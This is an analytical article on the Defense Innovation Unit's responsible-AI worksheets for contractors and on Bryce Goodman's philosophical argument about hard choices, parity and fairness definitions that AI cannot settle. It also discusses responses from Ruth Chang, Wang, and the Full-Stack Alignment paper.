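The procedure applies Goodman's earlier views by covering a system's effects on people as well as the data that goes into it, and by including auditing from the start. But it doesn't help a pedestrian find out why a drone fell. The DIU promised companies that it would keep their answers confidential and get permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. The worksheets help the buyer assess the seller, but they don't give affected people a claim against the organisation, as the GDPR's safeguards do.

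### Whether companies had to comply

*Ethics for an Automated Army*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, described guidelines that contractors "must follow". A DIU spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive" in VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). FedScoop pointed out that they applied only to the DIU's own contractors, a small part of the Pentagon's suppliers.

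A year later the DIU said explicitly that the guidelines were programme recommendations, not legal requirements. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* adds that a contract may require a company to follow them, usually by completing a worksheet that the DIU accepts. Some companies were confused enough by this to consult their lawyers.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) considers the process successful if a team has identified and documented the problems, even if it hasn't resolved them. This is sensible, because vendors will hide weaknesses if they expect punishment for admitting them, and the DIU wanted them to feel safe sharing risks. But a team can complete every worksheet properly and still field a system with a serious known flaw. The review describes no rule that would stop such a project, so whoever reads the answers decides whether it goes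 ahead.

### The first year of use

Eleven vendors tried the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) estimated that each stage's worksheet took 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours for a project that went through all three stages, with more for riskier systems. That is little time for a military purchase, but it leaves out the work of the DIU's own staff. Every project had a programme manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated responsible-AI team. The DIU called the demand on people "considerable" and acknowledged that its in-house experts had been integral to making the process work. An office without such experts would probably get less out of the same questions.

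Many vendors at first gave answers too short to judge. One was reluctant to describe how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets about its algorithm. The DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it did not need source code, which would not have answered the question. It wanted to know which metrics the company used in training and deployment, and the vendor agreed. Dun & Bradstreet made a similar plea against CK, and that dispute went on for years, but CK was a rejected customer, while the DIU had a contract to offer.

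The worst findings concern monitoring and auditing after delivery. In many cases the Pentagon had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system and relied on the vendor to do it. Customers rarely set aside money for this. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow or hesitant to share how they ran and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. The DIU knew of no audit that anyone in the defence establishment had carried out on a deployed AI system. Goodman had argued in 2016 that auditing should fill the gaps in the GDPR, and six years later Goodman's office recommended training Pentagon staff to audit AI systems.

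This weakness matters more than the short answers, because some failures only appear in use. The winning xView2 entry had excellent test results, and a careful team could have recorded them on a worksheet in good faith. Only someone who compared its maps with the actual buildings after the next disaster would have found the problem.

The DIU also reported a positive correlation between companies' grasp of responsible AI and their overall performance. It suggested that buyers could treat a responsible-AI strategy as a sign of general technical competence when comparing bids. The evidence for this is thin. The review gives no figures and does not explain how either quality was measured. With 11 vendors, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the same staff judged both qualities, a good impression of one could have influenced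 their judgment of the other. Even a real correlation might only mean that well-run companies with spare engineers are good at both building software and filling in forms, in which case making a weak company fill in the forms would not improve its software. The strategy could also become a less reliable sign of competence once buyers rewarded it, since any bidder can hire someone to write one.

### Goodman's defence of the guidelines

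When the guidelines came out in November 2021, Goodman told MIT Technology Review that no others in the Pentagon or the US government "go into this level of detail". That was probably true of the Pentagon but is more doubtful for the government as a whole. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had published a long AI accountability framework that June, with its own questions and audit procedures. Goodman and colleagues had already shared their work with civilian agencies, including the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Department of Transportation.

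According to VentureBeat's account of the interview, Goodman said the worksheets were no cure-all and could not offer a universally reliable way to fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm. He also said they might not apply to proposed national security systems that have "no route to responsible deployment". This could mean that a team working through the questions would find no acceptable answers and drop the project, in which case the guidelines would screen out such systems. It could also mean that these projects would go ahead without the worksheets, which would exempt the systems that most need screening.

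Critics also noticed that the guidelines do not address autonomous weapons. Goodman replied that officials higher up the chain make the rules for those. That is how the Pentagon works. A separate directive, first issued in 2012, governs autonomy in weapon systems, and an office that buys commercial prototypes cannot rewrite it. The first projects to use the guidelines were also fairly remote from the controversy: predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis.

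Still, the critics were asking about the content of the guidelines, while the reply is about who has the authority to permit weapons. The DIU could have included questions specific to weapons, such as how long an operator has to cancel a strike, and still left the permission to build them to others. Harms modelling is also hard to apply to a weapon, because its purpose is to harm some people. A team would have to separate intended from unintended harm before it could count either, and a general worksheet that must also work for a maintenance scheduler gives little help with that.

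### What became of them

The guidelines spread beyond the DIU. In 2021 Jared Dunnmon, the DIU's technical director for AI and another co-author, told Federal News Network that they were aimed at the DIU but that he hoped others would adopt them. The Pentagon published a department-wide strategy for responsible AI in June 2022, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later produced a Responsible AI Toolkit. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists the DIU's guidelines and worksheets among the materials that the toolkit builds on, along with civilian standards and more than 70 tools. Like the worksheets, the *Responsible AI Toolkit* has assessment questions that follow a project through its life, and it adds software and examples to help people answer them. The tools address a real complaint from 2022, when vendors often gave monitoring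 and explainability low priority because they lacked the resources, but they don't provide the missing money or auditors.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. The strategy rejected models with ideological "tuning" and called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The 2020 principles had mostly concerned the department's own care and restraint, but the new strategy treated restraint by suppliers as an obstacle.

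It is unclear whether the DIU still gives vendors the worksheets. Much of their content could remain useful under the new strategy, because a buyer in a hurry still wants to know whether a system beats the baseline and keeps working in the snow. The questions about harm are more vulnerable, because the strategy directs the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. A vendor could still write that some lawful use of its product is too dangerous, but it could not forbid that use under those terms.

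## Choices that Goodman says AI should not make

The DIU's worksheets ask a team to name a measure of success before it builds anything. Earlier in 2021, the year the DIU released them, Goodman had published a philosophy paper about choices for which no such measure exists. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI already predicts many things better than people do, and that people should hand many of their decisions over to it. The paper is about a smaller class of choices that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". The argument has five steps:

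1. Some choices are hard because the options are *on a par*. People can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. A single number can only rank one option as better than another, worse or equal.
3. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that gives the system a single number to maximise or minimise in training.
4. Machine learning therefore cannot resolve hard choices.
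5. Designing an AI system involves hard choices too, such as how to define fairness, and only people can settle those, by committing to an option.

Goodman takes the first step from Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence.

### Pie, sorbet and whipped cream

Even a small choice can be hard in Chang's sense, such as whether to go on holiday to Italy or Ethiopia. Marrying the person one loves is a big choice but may be an easy one. Goodman works through Chang's example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to that person.

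The taster tries the pie and the sorbet and finds neither tastier. They might be equally good, so Chang adds whipped cream to the pie. The taster likes this better than plain pie. If plain pie and sorbet were equally good, pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But the taster may still not find it tastier, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, even though neither was better.

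No set of scores fits these judgments. If pie and sorbet both score 10 and cream adds 1, pie with cream scores 11, which is higher than the sorbet's score. Changing the sorbet's score doesn't help, because then either the sorbet or the plain pie scores higher than the other.

One objection is that the taster may not know which dessert is better. Chang and Goodman reply that the taster lacks no information, having tried both desserts and being the authority on how they taste. Some philosophers still blame ignorance, which Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls a minority position. It is a reasonable one, because people may be poor at detecting small differences in their own enjoyment, and the cream might decide which dessert is better by a margin too small for them to notice.

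It may also be that the two options cannot be compared at all. Goodman distinguishes this from lacking a common unit. There is no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them. Chang argues that the options in a hard choice can be compared, because people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of them, which would make no sense if no comparison were possible. This is the least secure part of the case, because the whipped cream example shows only that neither dessert is better and that they are not equal, which would also be true if they were incomparable.

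Goodman's fourth step doesn't depend on the difference between parity and incomparability, because a single score can't rank incomparable options either. The difference does affect what a chooser should do next. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that, as far as the options themselves go, one may always flip a coin between incomparable options but never between options on a par. Wang disagrees about minor choices and thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, and the same seems true of choosing a dessert.

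### What a single number rules out

Goodman's third step covers the two main kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, the objective function measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth. In reinforcement learning, it rewards the results of actions. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has proposed that all goals amount to maximising such a reward over time. Goodman argues that if parity exists, Sutton's hypothesis is false for hard choices, and the hope of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to "solve intelligence" and then use it to "solve everything else" fails for them too.

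However, the step from training to decisions is too quick. A training objective scores the model's performance, not the options the model describes. For example, a classifier could read about two options and answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par". Its objective function is a single number that counts wrong answers, but the classifier can still answer "on a par". Goodman equates the objective function with a person's utility function only where the algorithm is meant to find the best option for that person, and the argument holds only in that case. Stephen Downes made a related objection to a column by Chang, arguing that deep learning systems "weigh multiple complex possibilities".

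Wang faults Goodman and Chang for not discussing large language models, which can discuss a hard choice and call it hard, but doubts that these models are a counterexample. Wang says a language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of someone choosing a holiday and has no holiday of its own at stake. Wang concedes that a model could in theory learn to label hard choices from human examples, but expects the data to be poor, because few people can reliably tell parity from indifference or doubt.

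Wang agrees with Goodman about systems that do choose by optimising. Engineers usually handle several aims either by combining them into one weighted score or by listing every option that no alternative beats on all aims at once, known as the Pareto front. A weighted score makes every choice look easy or tied. The Pareto front can't distinguish a hard choice from an absurdly easy one. It would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake scores higher on taste.

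To get around the problem, Wang suggests giving the system several objective functions with slightly different weights and letting it choose only when they all give the same answer. Here is how that might work for the desserts, with invented scores for richness and freshness.

| | Richness | Freshness | Total if richness counts 60% | Total if richness counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
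| Pie with cream | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Lemon sorbet | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Both columns rank pie with cream above plain pie, but one ranks both pies above the sorbet and the other ranks both below it. Two ordinary objective functions therefore produce the pattern in Chang's example. Wang has not tested the idea in a working system, and its dependence on the choice of weights is awkward. If the weights were 52% and 48%, both columns would rank pie with cream above the sorbet and the choice would become easy. So somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable before the system can identify hard choices.

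Goodman's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion. A system that maximises one fixed score will miss hard choices. A system with several scores might find them, but it still couldn't settle them, because it would have found only that its scores conflict.

### Learning values by watching people

Goodman directs the argument against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants machines to pursue human values. The machines would start out unsure what those values are and learn them by observing people's choices. The method builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward function that would explain it.

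Goodman objects that there may be no complete reward function to find. If Alice picks apple pie over sorbet, the learner infers that she finds pie at least as tasty, and predicts that she would also pick pie with cream over sorbet. Neither the inference nor the prediction follows if the desserts are on a par. Alice may have had no preference until she chose, in which case earlier observation could not have revealed one.

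Goodman supports this with research in psychology. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic describe studies in which people's answers differ systematically depending on whether they are asked to choose between options or to price them, although the two methods should agree. This is good evidence that people often form preferences on the spot, but weaker evidence for parity, since someone swayed by the form of a question hasn't committed to anything. Goodman also calls inconsistency "a mark of agency", but it may just be error.

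Behaviour also reveals more than Goodman allows. Designers of such learners often assume that people choose with some noise, picking each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. Suppose Alice picks pie over sorbet half the time, and pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time. On this model, pie and sorbet have equal utility and cream adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so she should also pick pie with cream over sorbet 95% of the time. If she does so only 55% of the time, no single utility function fits her choices, and the learner can detect this from those choices alone.

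A machine could not discover the reason for a choice from the choice alone. As Wang points out, someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over, and the booking looks the same in each case. A machine could ask, and Russell's machines have a reason to ask because they are uncertain which reward function a person has. But Goodman's objection still applies to any machine that assumes there is one.

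### Which kind of fairness

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Fairness is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, meaning that people can argue about its correct use indefinitely, with respectable arguments on each side. People can discuss fairness without agreeing on a definition, but a programmer needs a formula, and Goodman cites a survey that lists more than 21.

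The formulas also conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as being qualified for a job. They set out three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% are in fact qualified, and the same holds for every other score.
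- *Balance for the positive class*: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

Goodman's paraphrase turns the two balance conditions into conditions on the people an algorithm recommends or rejects, and Goodman explains them as using the same cutoff for men and women. An employer could easily use one cutoff with calibrated scores, so the paraphrased conditions don't conflict with calibration. Goodman's argument works only with the original conditions, which depend on who is actually qualified.

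Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, and the algorithm gives everyone their group's true rate as a score. The scores are calibrated, but both balance conditions fail because qualified people average 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other, and so do unqualified people. Giving everyone 0.35 would meet both balance conditions, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

More informative scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* that of unqualified people. Balance requires each average to be the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's overall average equal its true rate. In the first group, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, so *y* = 1 − *x*. In the second, 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2, so *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both can be true only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the algorithm never makes a mistake. Kleinberg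 and colleagues proved that, in general, all three conditions hold together only with perfect prediction or equal rates in the two groups. They also showed that even approximate versions of the conditions require something close to one of those cases.

From this Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par. But the theorem shows only that the definitions can't all be satisfied at once, and a choice with a clear best answer can also require giving something up. One definition might be right for hiring and another for medical tests. Or people might disagree because each has a different firm ranking, whereas parity is a relation between options that holds even for a single, fully informed judge. To show parity, Goodman would need a test like the whipped cream example. Goodman could start with a calibrated hiring tool and a balanced one, neither of which seems fairer, and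 make the calibrated one slightly fairer in some respect. If it still isn't fairer overall than the balanced tool, the two were not equally fair. Goodman doesn't run this test, though it seems plausible that some pairs of tools would pass it.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that this conflict is "equally true" of scores from human decision-makers. A hiring committee that estimates candidates' chances faces the same mathematical constraint. Using an algorithm mostly makes it harder to avoid saying which condition was given up.

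### Whether a machine can commit

Chang says that when reasons run out, a person can create a new one by committing, which means putting their will behind some feature of an option. An employer that commits to equal average scores for qualified men and women has a reason to buy software that delivers them. Because the reason comes from the act of committing, a machine that perfectly predicted the employer's commitment would still not have made that commitment. This is a fairly good argument that a machine can't commit *for* someone else.

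Goodman states that only people, as moral agents, can commit to a conception of fairness, but the earlier steps of his argument don't establish this. They show that ranking options by a single number can't settle a hard choice, whether a person or a machine does the ranking. People must therefore add something other than ranking, and the limits of objective functions don't show that machines lack it. A program could pick an option at random, give more weight to whatever favoured it, and apply the new weight from then on. Most people would hesitate to call that a commitment, but explaining why requires a theory of the will, and the paper offers only Chang's account of how people use theirs.

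Wang tries to fill the gap by arguing that no known technology lets an AI system revise its aims the way people do. Systems that modify their own rewards do so within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. This may well be correct, but it is a claim about current technology, whereas Goodman claimed that the limit is theoretical.

Goodman makes a stronger case that AI should not make these choices. Choosing a definition of fairness also means deciding what matters, and people can avoid that decision by *drifting*, Chang's word for choosing without standing behind the choice. Goodman compares drifting to what Hannah Arendt observed in people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. The comparison is heavy for a hiring tool, but an employer that keeps its software's default definition has drifted in this sense. Goodman suspects that research on fair algorithms has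 had little effect because organisations won't commit to a definition unless a law makes them. Someone would also have to choose a definition before testing outputs could solve the 2016 paper's discrimination dilemma.

Still, Alice eats the sorbet she commits to, whereas rejected applicants have to live with a definition of fairness that the employer committed to. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) adapt Chang's ideas to this situation, in which several parties have different interests and unequal power. They want developers to give affected people ways to challenge how a system defines its goals. Goodman explains why a person should choose, and Dobbe and colleagues say more than he does about which people should.

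### Chang's reply

Chang draws a different lesson from Goodman's "hard limit". Banks and social networks already let algorithms decide, and Chang doubts that any government could confine AI to giving advice. Chang argues that if machines are going to choose for people and share their values, they should face hard choices too, and proposes designing them to recognise such choices and bring in a person when they arise.

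In a talk in Oxford in February 2025, Chang attributed the problem to "two fundamental mistakes about human values embedded in AI design", according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes the research project that develops the idea. In it, Chang objects to the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and to systems that approximate human values with "surface-level data points". A public AI safety grant funds a year's work on simplified models. Chang leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine.

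Recruitment is one test case. Suppose one candidate is more productive and another works better with colleagues, and the system finds them on a par. It flags the choice, and the hiring committee decides what matters most for this job. That decision settles the case and changes how the algorithm treats later candidates. The team is also building an app that helps people with choices in their own lives by setting out the values at stake and prompting them to say what they are willing to commit to.

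Wang's doubts about this approach are mostly practical. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. A recruiter can wait for a committee, but if the system flags hundreds of hard choices a day, the people who have to settle them will probably start to click through them, and so drift again.

Goodman seems to have moved towards Chang's position. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, Goodman is leading an early-stage project with senior American and British military leaders to build personalised algorithms for commanders. The algorithms would recognise hard choices in war games and in the field, and help a commander work through them by reference to values. Chang and Russell are both involved, although Goodman had criticised Russell's approach. The faculty calls Goodman "Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Defense", which may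 be a loose description of the DIU job. The project fits the 2021 paper well enough, provided the commander is the one who commits to a choice, though commanders may have little time to do so in combat.

Chang remains pessimistic about mainstream AI. The headline of her interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), quotes her warning that on the current path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment".

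### Full-Stack Alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Edelman and colleagues posted on 3 December 2025, is also based on the complaint that numbers leave out something important about values. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, led the work. Goodman is one of 33 authors and is not marked as a core contributor, so the paper is a poor guide to Goodman's own views. Chang commented on a draft.

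The "stack" is the chain of institutions between a person and the wider economy. For example, someone wants meaningful connection with friends. A social media platform records that as daily active users, advertisers as ad impressions, and investors as quarterly revenue. Each level can do well by its own measure while the person still lacks that connection. Edelman and colleagues conclude that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough if the operator's own goals are flawed, and that AI and institutions need to be aligned together.

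Edelman and colleagues criticize two common ways of representing what people value. One is lists of preferences, which record what someone chose but not why. A person who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and a choice driven by addiction counts as much as one driven by love. Economists have tried to filter out distorted preferences, but Edelman and colleagues reply that filtering requires a view about what is good for people.

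Edelman and colleagues also criticize using plain text to tell AI what to value. Suppose a chatbot told to "be helpful" is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't settle which it should do. Text can also include slogans, which may signal loyalty to a political side more than any value. This criticism is strongest against bare instructions. Edelman and colleagues exempt law, because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpreting their words. A set of written principles with explanations and an order of priority would fall somewhere between bare instructions and law.

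They instead propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how sentences are formed but not what people say with them. For example, a model might accept only things people care about for their own sake, or only norms that a community actually practises. It might also require a new value to correct an error in the one it replaces.

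Their worked example comes from earlier research by three of them, who asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants and led them from their verdicts to the considerations behind them. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up caring that the girl could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% called the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

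Edelman and colleagues apply the approach to five areas. AI assistants would learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and not just a longer life. AI moderators would understand social norms well enough not to ban minority users for reclaiming slurs. AI negotiators would make commitments based on shared values. In the economy, intermediaries would pay companies for how much they improve customers' lives. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a gym that is paid for its members' lasting vitality instead of collecting fees from them. AI representatives would help democracies regulate as fast as AI develops, by working from voters' values when there is no time for a poll.

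Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Their economic proposal is also in tension with their diagnosis. To pay a gym for vitality, someone must convert vitality into an amount of money, and the gym would then have a strong incentive to chase that figure, as platforms chase daily users. They say that any measure of flourishing must resist manipulation, but they leave open how to build one.

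Wang raised a different problem with an earlier paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, a core contributor to this one, and others. That paper proposed aligning AI with the norms of particular social roles instead of preferences, but those norms can also conflict, with no fact about which should take priority. The same could happen in a moral graph. If two values are on a par, there is no correct answer about which is wiser, and an algorithm that picks one anyway makes the hard choice for everyone.
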